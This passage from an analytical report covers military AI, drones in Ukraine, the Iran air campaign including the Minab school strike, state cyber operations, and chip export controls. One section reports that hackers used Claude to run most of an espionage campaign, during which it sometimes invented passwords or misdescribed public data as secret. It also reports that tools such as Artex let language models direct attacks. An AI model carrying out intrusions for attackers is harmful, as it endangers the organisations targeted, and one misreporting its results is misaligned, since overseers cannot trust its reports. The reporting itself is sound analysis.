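| Find | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone imagery; puts other intelligence on the same map | Choose where to look |
| Identify | Suggests a label for each object | Confirm or reject the label |
| Decide | Ranks targets; proposes aircraft or missiles by distance, time and fuel | Approve the target and the weapon; judge the risk to civilians |
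| Strike | Sends the order; steers some drones in the last part of their flight | Give the order; fly most drones |
| Assess | Sorts damage reports and drafts new target lists | Judge what the strike hit; investigate mistakes |

AI helps most with the first two steps, because armed forces collect far more images than their staff can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images Maxar collects in a day. Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target for an analyst to check. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, combined 179 sources of data.

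In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. AI may explain only part of this gain. Before Maven, staff moved information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, and a single shared database would have saved much of that work without AI.

### Drones at the front in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had experimented with small military drones for years before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Ukraine then came to depend on them because it was short of artillery shells and air-defence missiles, according to OSW (2025), a Polish state research institute. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from its camera. Other drones drop bombs, carry supplies or look for targets. Russia uses all these types and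 also sends long-range Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities and power stations.

Ukraine's government supplies most of the figures, and it wants to show its allies that money for drones gets results. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports the government's claim that drone video confirmed every hit it counted in 2025. Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026) gives the defence ministry's figures for 2026. The ministry released them two days after the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had made drones a priority, resigned. Fedorov supplied the figures on Russia's winter attacks in Euromaidan Press' *254 soldiers per square kilometer* (2026).

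Euromaidan Press (2026), a pro-Ukrainian news site, also published estimates of how many FPV drones each side launches. *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* is by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that has less of a stake in the war but has to rely largely on Ukrainian reports.

| Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
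| 2025 | 819,737 successful Ukrainian drone strikes; drones destroyed over 80% of targets | Fedorov, in Kyiv Post |
| October 2025 | Drones caused 70–80% of Russian casualties | OSW |
| December 2025 | 17% of Russia's Shahed-type drones hit, or 28% of those built to strike | Institute for Science and International Security |
| Winter 2025–26 | Russia launched about 27,000 Shaheds; Ukraine stopped up to 90% of attack drones | Fedorov, in Euromaidan Press |
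| January to June 2026 | Ukrainian drone strikes rose from 105,800 a month to 200,218 | Defence ministry, in Hodunova |
| January to mid-July 2026 | Drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers | Defence ministry, in Hodunova |
| First half of 2026 | Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion, twice as much as a year earlier | Defence ministry, in Hodunova |
| June 2026 | Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones; Ukraine launched about 50% more | Euromaidan Press |

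These figures probably overstate the drones' share of the damage, because drones film their own attacks while the damage from a shell may go unseen. Still, drones would remain the main cause of Russian casualties even if the estimates were considerably too high. Figures for Ukrainian losses to Russian drones are much scarcer, since Ukraine has little reason to publish them.

Many drones miss. If the June figures are right, fewer than half of Ukraine's FPV drones hit a target that month, because it launched about 450,000 of them and its drones of every type hit about 200,000 targets. A successful strike therefore costs much more than a single drone.

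Shahed drones get through less often, but Russia launches so many that Ukraine's cities still suffer. Even if Ukraine had stopped 90% of them throughout the winter, about 2,700 would have got past its defences. Larger attacks have not always been more effective. The Institute for Science and International Security found that 40–50% of drones hit on some days when Russia sent 100 to 200, but only about 5% did in some attacks that were very large or went deep into Ukraine.

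### How jamming moved guidance onto the drone

An FPV drone pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. The links tend to fail close to the target, because jammers often protect valuable equipment and because hills and buildings block radio waves as the drone descends.

Crews first responded to jamming by changing frequencies, and their opponents learned to jam the new ones. Both armies then began using drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. The cable is immune to radio jamming, but it adds weight and can snag or break. Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones fail to hit their targets as much as 80% of the time.

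With onboard guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows that shape in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video feed. Forces News reports that the British-Ukrainian Octopus, a drone that intercepts other drones, uses image recognition to guide itself in the last phase of flight.

As with the American Switchblade, a person still chooses the target, but if the link fails and a civilian then comes into view, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. Russia's V2U reportedly goes further by choosing targets itself. But Steckler reported in August 2026 that drones in general still need a lot of pilot involvement.

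Each side adapts quickly to the other. An analyst quoted by Army Technology says countermeasures can make even the best drones useless within a few weeks. Ukraine reportedly has about 900 drone makers and 300 companies that work on electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

Defences against Shaheds have improved almost as fast. Ukrainian interceptor drones doubled their success rate in four months, according to Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats*, an article from a Ukrainian government outlet. Russia has responded with jet-powered Shaheds.

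Such rapid change can leave an army with what the Australian Army Research Centre calls a "zoo of drones", so Ukrainian manufacturers have begun to adopt standard designs with interchangeable parts.

### The Delta system

Delta, the Ukrainian software that PLA writers have studied, gives units a shared digital map. When a reconnaissance drone crew spots a Russian howitzer and marks its position, other units see the mark, and any unit with a suitable weapon in range and standing permission to fire can attack at once. The drone can then film the result so that everyone knows whether the howitzer needs to be hit again.

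Delta and Maven both save time by bringing scattered information together. The main difference is that Delta serves small units at the front, while Maven has so far served mostly large headquarters. According to DroneXL, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Senate that the Army could not match Delta. But a shared map also spreads errors. If someone marks a civilian van as a military vehicle, every unit nearby sees the mistake.

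### The air campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), an average of about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defence targets.

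Senior officials have said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, though he did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop. The evidence on Anthropic's Claude comes mostly from the press. Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

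It is hard to tell how much AI increased the pace. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that Israel reported hitting 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024. This shows that such a pace was possible without Maven, though not necessarily without AI, since Israel has its own targeting software. Planners can also prepare the first day's targets months or years in advance.

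After the first day, the supply of targets probably no longer limited the pace of US strikes. An official had credited Maven with processing up to 5,000 targets a day, but after three weeks US forces were striking only 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported in Al-Monitor (2026). The number of aircraft, missiles and sites worth hitting must have mattered more.

Palantir, which sells the software, makes much bigger claims. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said one person had done in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, according to Rudaw (2026). Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran.

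Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented error of the campaign happened on its first day, when two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media gave higher figures. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were responsible.

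The school building had once been part of a military base. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were blue and pink. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled it as military, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026).

The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Senator Kaine's office (2026) asks in a letter why the Pentagon ignored an analyst's concerns and why the school stayed on the target list for years after American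 intelligence had warned against it.

Accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the site in its recommendations and that some Central Command staff had trusted the system too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack.

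Both accounts could be correct. If the database listed the school as a military site, Maven could have ranked it among the targets without detecting the mistake. A busy officer might then have mistaken the recommendation for new evidence when it only repeated an old label. Specialists call this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias". Human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver sees only the same outdated information.

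Cuts to the staff who check for risks to civilians may also have contributed. The Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were and study the risks to them before attacks, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike.

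In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, without adequately verifying it. Cohen's sources instead say commanders thought the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which it says killed 22 civilians, though Central Command denies striking the city.

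President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed final assessment that normally follows such a strike. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late October. Earlier findings could have helped officers who were still choosing targets in Iran.

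### Revolution or continuity?

Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine amount to a "revolution in military affairs", strategists' term for a structural shift in how wars work. Cheap drones let a small team destroy a tank that costs thousands of times as much. They also make it dangerous for either side to gather troops, drive supplies forward or leave a gun in the open. Carnegie adds that Iran's drones have caused trouble for American and Gulf forces, evidence that the effects reach beyond Ukraine.

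The political scientist Stephen Biddle is the best-known advocate of continuity. In his 2023 Foreign Affairs essay *Back in the Trenches*, he argued that soldiers still survive modern firepower mainly through cover, concealment and dispersal, and that attacks still depend on infantry, armour and artillery working together. He pointed out that tank losses in Ukraine were comparable to those of the Second World War. Biddle wrote before drones were causing most of the casualties, so his figures cannot show what has changed since. But soldiers have adapted to drones by spreading out and hiding, which fits his argument well.

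Artillery provides evidence for both sides. *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* (Petrov, 2026) reports Fedorov saying in 2026 that Ukraine needed newer shells because guns firing the older M107 have to move inside the "kill zones" that drones patrol. Drones have therefore pushed artillery back, yet a country with hundreds of thousands of drones a month still wants better shells. Casualty figures may also understate artillery's contribution, because if shelling forces soldiers out of a trench and a drone then kills them, the figures attribute the deaths to the drone.

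Drones may owe some of their success in Ukraine to special conditions. Neither side controls the air, and Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked shells. The historian Jeremy Black, cited in a War on the Rocks article, gave a similar explanation for the medieval "age of cavalry". Horsemen did well against poor infantry, because the institutions that had once trained disciplined foot soldiers had collapsed.

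Much of the disagreement is about whether a revolution has to change who wins. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, sees a revolution in tactics but doubts that drones will stay decisive as defences improve. Russian troops were still advancing in early 2026 despite enormous losses. Ukraine, meanwhile, had about 200,000 soldiers absent without leave, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is leading a military revolution but needs more Western support* (2026). Ukraine's lead in FPV drones has helped it defend with fewer soldiers, but it still needs infantry to hold ground.

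There is strong evidence that drones have changed tactics, but much weaker evidence that drones or AI have changed which side wins. The case that they have revolutionised warfare is even weaker in Iran, where AI made the air campaign faster but American aircraft and missiles still caused most of the destruction, against a country with much weaker defences.

### Would the same happen over Taiwan?

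Geography limits how far the lessons apply to a war over Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, well beyond the reach of most FPV drones. China would first have to get ships and aircraft across, and the most important weapons at that stage would be missiles, mines, submarines, armed drone boats and larger drones. FPV drones could become very useful to Taiwan if Chinese troops reached its beaches, since landing craft and soldiers on open sand have little cover. Chinese troops could also benefit from FPV drones once ashore.

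Biddle's points about cover and dispersal would apply on the island, where mobile missile launchers could hide in cities, tunnels and mountains. Ships at sea can spread out but have far fewer places to hide, so better sensors and software might help an attacker more against a fleet than they have on land.

In a war with China, the United States could not count on using Maven as freely as it did in Iran. Maven depends on satellites, data links and large headquarters, and the PLA plans to attack all three. American staff might have to work with late or missing data when they had the most targets to check.

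Supply would be another problem, because China could try to blockade Taiwan, while Ukraine receives weapons and parts overland from its neighbours. Ukraine has also had years to find out which drones work, time that Taiwan and the United States might not have.

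## How is the rivalry fought through networks and information in peacetime?

In peacetime the three powers spy through each other's networks, spread propaganda under false names and, in some cases, keep hidden access to systems they may want to disrupt later. These activities have rarely led to armed retaliation. By late 2026 hackers were using AI agents to run most or all of an intrusion. This has made attacks faster and cheaper, and criminals can now carry out more of the operations that once required a state's resources.

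### Why hostile acts online stop short of war

Breaking into a network costs very little compared with building a submarine, and the intruders can work from an office in their own country. Governments and companies worldwide use the same routers and software, so a single flaw can expose thousands of them.

Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, is slow. Hackers usually connect through compromised devices in other countries, so investigators may at first trace an intrusion only as far as somebody's home router. A government that identifies the culprit may not want to publish its evidence, because that could reveal its own spying. By then months may have passed, and few leaders would start a war over an intrusion that killed nobody.

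Espionage means stealing information, and most governments accept that their rivals will try it. Pre-positioning means gaining access to a system so as to cause damage later. Disruption is the damage itself, such as a power cut. Influence operations try to shape what people believe.

It is often hard to tell espionage from pre-positioning for an attack. An intruder who can copy a power company's files may also be able to interfere with its operations, and the company cannot tell what the intruder intends. States break into foreign networks partly to find out what threatens them, but each intrusion looks like a threat to the state that discovers it. Ben Buchanan called this the "cybersecurity dilemma" in a book of that name. It fits the upper row of Jervis's table, where states cannot tell others' offensive preparations from defensive ones.

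### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American infrastructure, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

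The US cyber defence agency, CISA (2024), judged in a joint advisory with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI that the group wanted to be in position for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. The agencies based this on their work at organisations the group had compromised. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, according to Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory*, so the earliest break-ins probably came well before 2021.

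The choice of targets is the best evidence of preparation. A water utility has few secrets worth years of effort, but American forces could be slower to respond if water, power or transport failed during a war over Taiwan. *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says* (Demarest, 2024) also describes this danger. Still, this is an inference about intentions, and American officials have not publicly reported that Volt Typhoon used its access to shut anything down. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had hinted at a link between the intrusions and American support for Taiwan. Beijing publicly denies any role.

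Early in 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hacked devices that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was using to hide its activity. The group then relied more on another system, which the American telecoms company Lumen calls Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers can rebuild a chain of devices in under two minutes and use it for about four hours. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, but its researchers say they cannot see the whole campaign. Energy Department facilities were also affected, according to sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a China-backed operation against the same department and power companies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt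 China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to the Chinese state, spied on telephone companies. In December 2024 the White House said the group had breached at least nine American telecoms firms. The hackers collected records of who called whom and intercepted some calls and messages of people in politics and government. They also reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which could show Beijing which of its agents the FBI was watching. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries.

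Salt Typhoon did serious damage to American security, but most of what is known about it fits ordinary espionage. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said of an earlier Chinese theft of US personnel files that he would have done the same to China without hesitation. But access to telephone networks could also help an attacker disrupt them, so the United States cannot safely assume that the hackers only wanted to listen.

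### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian army was among its customers. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

The attack also spread well beyond Ukraine. A German wind-turbine maker lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines, though they kept generating electricity. In Ukraine, commanders could still give orders, even though Russia had timed the attack for the moment when it would matter most. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cyber official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications but later said that the army had used satellite links mainly as a backup. Ukraine also soon received terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX.

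### The American doctrine of persistent engagement

US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement" in 2018. Its planners argued that waiting for a serious attack and threatening punishment does little good because opponents hack all the time. They wanted American teams to work continuously inside foreign networks to study hackers' tools and obstruct their operations.

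On the day of the American midterm elections in November 2018, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran Russian propaganda on American social media. The operation briefly interrupted the company's work. The Washington Post reported it a few months later, and President Trump confirmed it in 2020.

Supporters of the doctrine say that regular contact teaches each side what the other will tolerate. The risk is that the other side mistakes an effort to obstruct its operations for preparation for an attack. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed malicious software inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Trump denied the report. If the report was right, the United States was doing much the same thing in Russia that it accuses China of doing in America.

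There is little sign that the doctrine has weakened China. *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations study by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. It still recommends more such operations, along with sanctions, better-secured software and more federal staff. Its evidence better supports the defensive measures, because Volt Typhoon survived the loss of a network but cannot easily use a flaw once it is fixed.

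### Chinese and Russian accusations

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claims that American agencies invented the case against Volt Typhoon. In 2022 Chinese authorities also said the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees as suspects in cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, and that October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

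Russia's security service, the FSB, said in June 2023 that the NSA had worked with Apple's help to infect several thousand iPhones, including those of foreign diplomats in Russia. Apple denied helping any government. The Russian security company Kaspersky found advanced spyware on its employees' iPhones but did not say which state was responsible.

Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, but dismissing them all would be a mistake. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei. American claims about China have had more outside scrutiny because security companies and allied governments have investigated some of the same intrusions.

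### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic, which could see the activity on its own systems, attributed it to China but published little evidence that others could use to check this.

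A year later, attackers had cheaper tools. In summer 2026, a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free security-testing tool that lets almost any language model direct a series of attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that users most often choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. The developer withdrew Artex in October, but copies still circulate. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that both criminals and states use it.

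On 16 November Google described what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. The analysts inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. (A Trump executive order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The FBI did not identify those responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

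| Activity | Who was behind it | Tied to a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Yes, with high confidence |
| Attack through the software company ConnectWise, 2026 | Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Microsoft, cited by Greig | Yes |
| An automated attack system, probably for espionage | A "China-nexus" group, according to Google, cited by Otto | Suspected |
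| Theft of passwords for AI services | "Chinese-nexus" groups, according to Amazon, cited by Greig | Not shown |
| Attacks on South Korean financial firms | Hackers seeking money, according to the FBI | No |
| Fully automated attack that apparently targeted French websites | Russian-speaking hackers, according to Google | No |
| Campaigns in the warning of 5 December | Unknown | No |

A hacker who speaks Russian or uses a Chinese model does not necessarily work for Moscow or Beijing. Shared tools make attribution even harder, because a spy using Artex may be difficult to distinguish from a thief.

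Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI has changed the speed, cost and persistence of attacks. Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive had predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

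A week after its statement, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title is hard to reconcile with the view that little has changed. But familiar kinds of attack can still overwhelm defenders if there are enough of them. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that hackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Its analysts also warn that AI is giving groups with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

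The present tools have a serious drawback for states because they make many rapid attempts that defenders can easily detect. They therefore suit quick theft better than an operation like Volt Typhoon, which depends on staying hidden for years. The NCSC expects this may change if developers start to prioritize stealth.

### Propaganda and its audience

Generative AI lets a small team write posts in many languages, create pictures of people who do not exist and clone a politician's voice. Getting people to pay attention has been much harder. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender on a television station's website, and he rebutted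 it almost at once.

AI-generated propaganda can persuade people who read it. In an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024, about 24% of Americans agreed with the main claims of several propaganda articles when they had not read them, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Participants did not choose what they read, and the experiment measured their opinions immediately afterward.

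Outside experiments, propaganda often reaches people who already agree with it. Eady and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2023) studied Russian posts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covers only one platform and one campaign, from before generative AI.

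The United States has run covert campaigns too. Researchers at Stanford and the analysis company Graphika examined a set of pro-Western fake accounts in 2022 and found that most of their posts received only a handful of likes or shares. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly spread doubts about China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. A campaign with little measured effect can still do harm if it discourages some people from getting vaccinated, or if its exposure makes the public distrust genuine information.

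Propagandists may now be targeting chatbots as well as people. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard asked the chatbots specifically about those claims, so ordinary users would see them much less often.

### Undersea cables and satellite internet

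More than 95% of data between continents travels through cables on the seabed. Ships damage cables somewhere in the world every few days, mostly by accident with anchors or fishing gear, so deliberate damage is easy to deny. In December 2024 the Eagle S, a tanker linked to Russia's oil trade, dragged its anchor across a power cable and several data cables in the Gulf of Finland. A Finnish court dismissed the case against the ship's officers in October 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction. By contrast, a Taiwanese court sentenced a Chinese captain to three years in prison in June 2025 for deliberately cutting a cable, though the verdict did not establish that Beijing had ordered it.

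The powers also compete over who builds the cables. The United States has blocked direct links to Hong Kong for fear of Chinese spying, and has used pressure and subsidies to help an American supplier win contracts over a Chinese rival. Each side's concern is plausible because whoever owns or builds a cable may be able to tap it.

Satellite internet can serve as a backup when ships' anchors cut undersea cables. Starlink has thousands of satellites in low orbit, so an enemy cannot disable the service by destroying a few. But dependence on Starlink gives one company, SpaceX, great influence over a war. Russian troops in Ukraine used smuggled terminals until SpaceX blocked them in February 2026. China is building two networks of its own, each meant to have more than 10,000 satellites.

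### A substitute for force or a preparation for it?

States have sometimes used cyber operations in place of bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, when Israel was considering air strikes. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off retaliatory strikes and Cyber Command attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Neither operation settled the dispute, and American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

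The cyberattack on Viasat was clearly meant to prepare for the use of force. In January 2026, after American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, Trump suggested that American technical expertise had turned off the city's lights. The United States has not said how much of the power cut was caused by hacking.

Cyber attacks seem to have less influence once fighting is under way. Kostyuk and Zhukov (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2019) compared cyber attacks with battlefield events in eastern Ukraine and Syria and found that the attacks had little effect on the fighting. A surprise cyber attack prepared over several years might have more effect than the mostly simple ones in their data.

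China could use Volt Typhoon's access to slow American forces after a war began, or threaten to use it to keep Washington out. Ferren and colleagues expect Beijing to seek both peacetime leverage and wartime disruption. Organisers of a recent exercise on Taiwan want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*. China might see such attacks as an alternative to invasion, but if the power failed on Guam, American commanders could easily think an invasion had begun.

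## Do controls on chips and AI models hold back a rival's military?

American export controls, legal limits on selling technology to named countries or buyers, have made the best AI chips harder for China to get but have not kept them from the PLA. The controls probably slow military work that needs frontier models, but they do little to limit drones and missiles, which run on less advanced chips. China can also retaliate by withholding materials and parts that Western weapons depend on.

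### From a chip to a weapon

Computing power became a military concern because it largely determines how fast a country can develop AI, as the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models.

Chips usually contribute to Chinese command systems through civilian companies. A company links thousands of chips in a data centre to train a general-purpose model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, a military laboratory can download them and adapt the model to its own reports and images. Officers can then use the adapted model at a headquarters, or engineers can train a smaller one that fits on a drone.

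The later steps need far fewer chips. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold it. Controls therefore affect training new frontier models most and running finished ones least. The table gives a rough ranking of military uses.

| Military use | What it needs | Likely effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
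| Steering a drone to a target its pilot has picked | A small processor on board | Very small |
| Recognising ships or vehicles in drone video | A small, specialised model | Small |
| Translating and summarising intelligence | A good general-purpose model, though an older one may do | Moderate |
| Simulating weapons or cracking passwords | Many chips, but no frontier model | Moderate |
| Finding unknown software flaws or planning complex operations | A frontier model and enough chips to run many copies | Large |

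### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, introduced the first broad limits on AI chips for China. It cited military-civil fusion, since a chip sold to a Chinese company might end up serving the armed forces. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 there, so it designed a reduced version, the A800, that complied with the rules. BIS restricted that chip too in October 2023. A month later, it required licences for advanced chips going to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

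In January 2025, the Biden administration announced worldwide licensing rules known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The aim was to have the world's AI run "on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump then allowed some sales to China that the earlier rules had blocked. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that sellers must show that American customers have enough chips, and the importer must keep foreign militaries from using the chips remotely.

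Another condition bars buyers from transferring the weights of models trained on these chips to users they have not disclosed to BIS, according to Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door Increasing AI Chip Exports China*. Read literally, this would stop Chinese companies from publishing such models openly, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do with their models. The condition would be very hard to enforce because an outsider cannot easily tell which chips were used to train a model.

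Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre that somebody else owned, in Malaysia for example. BIS's 2023 rule on foreign subsidiaries did not prevent this. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the rule still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 760 H200 chips' worth, far less than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

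The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips.

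Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China may buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### American chips in PLA purchasing documents

As head of Nvidia, Huang argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. McFaul and Bresnick dispute this in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET, April 2026). They found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

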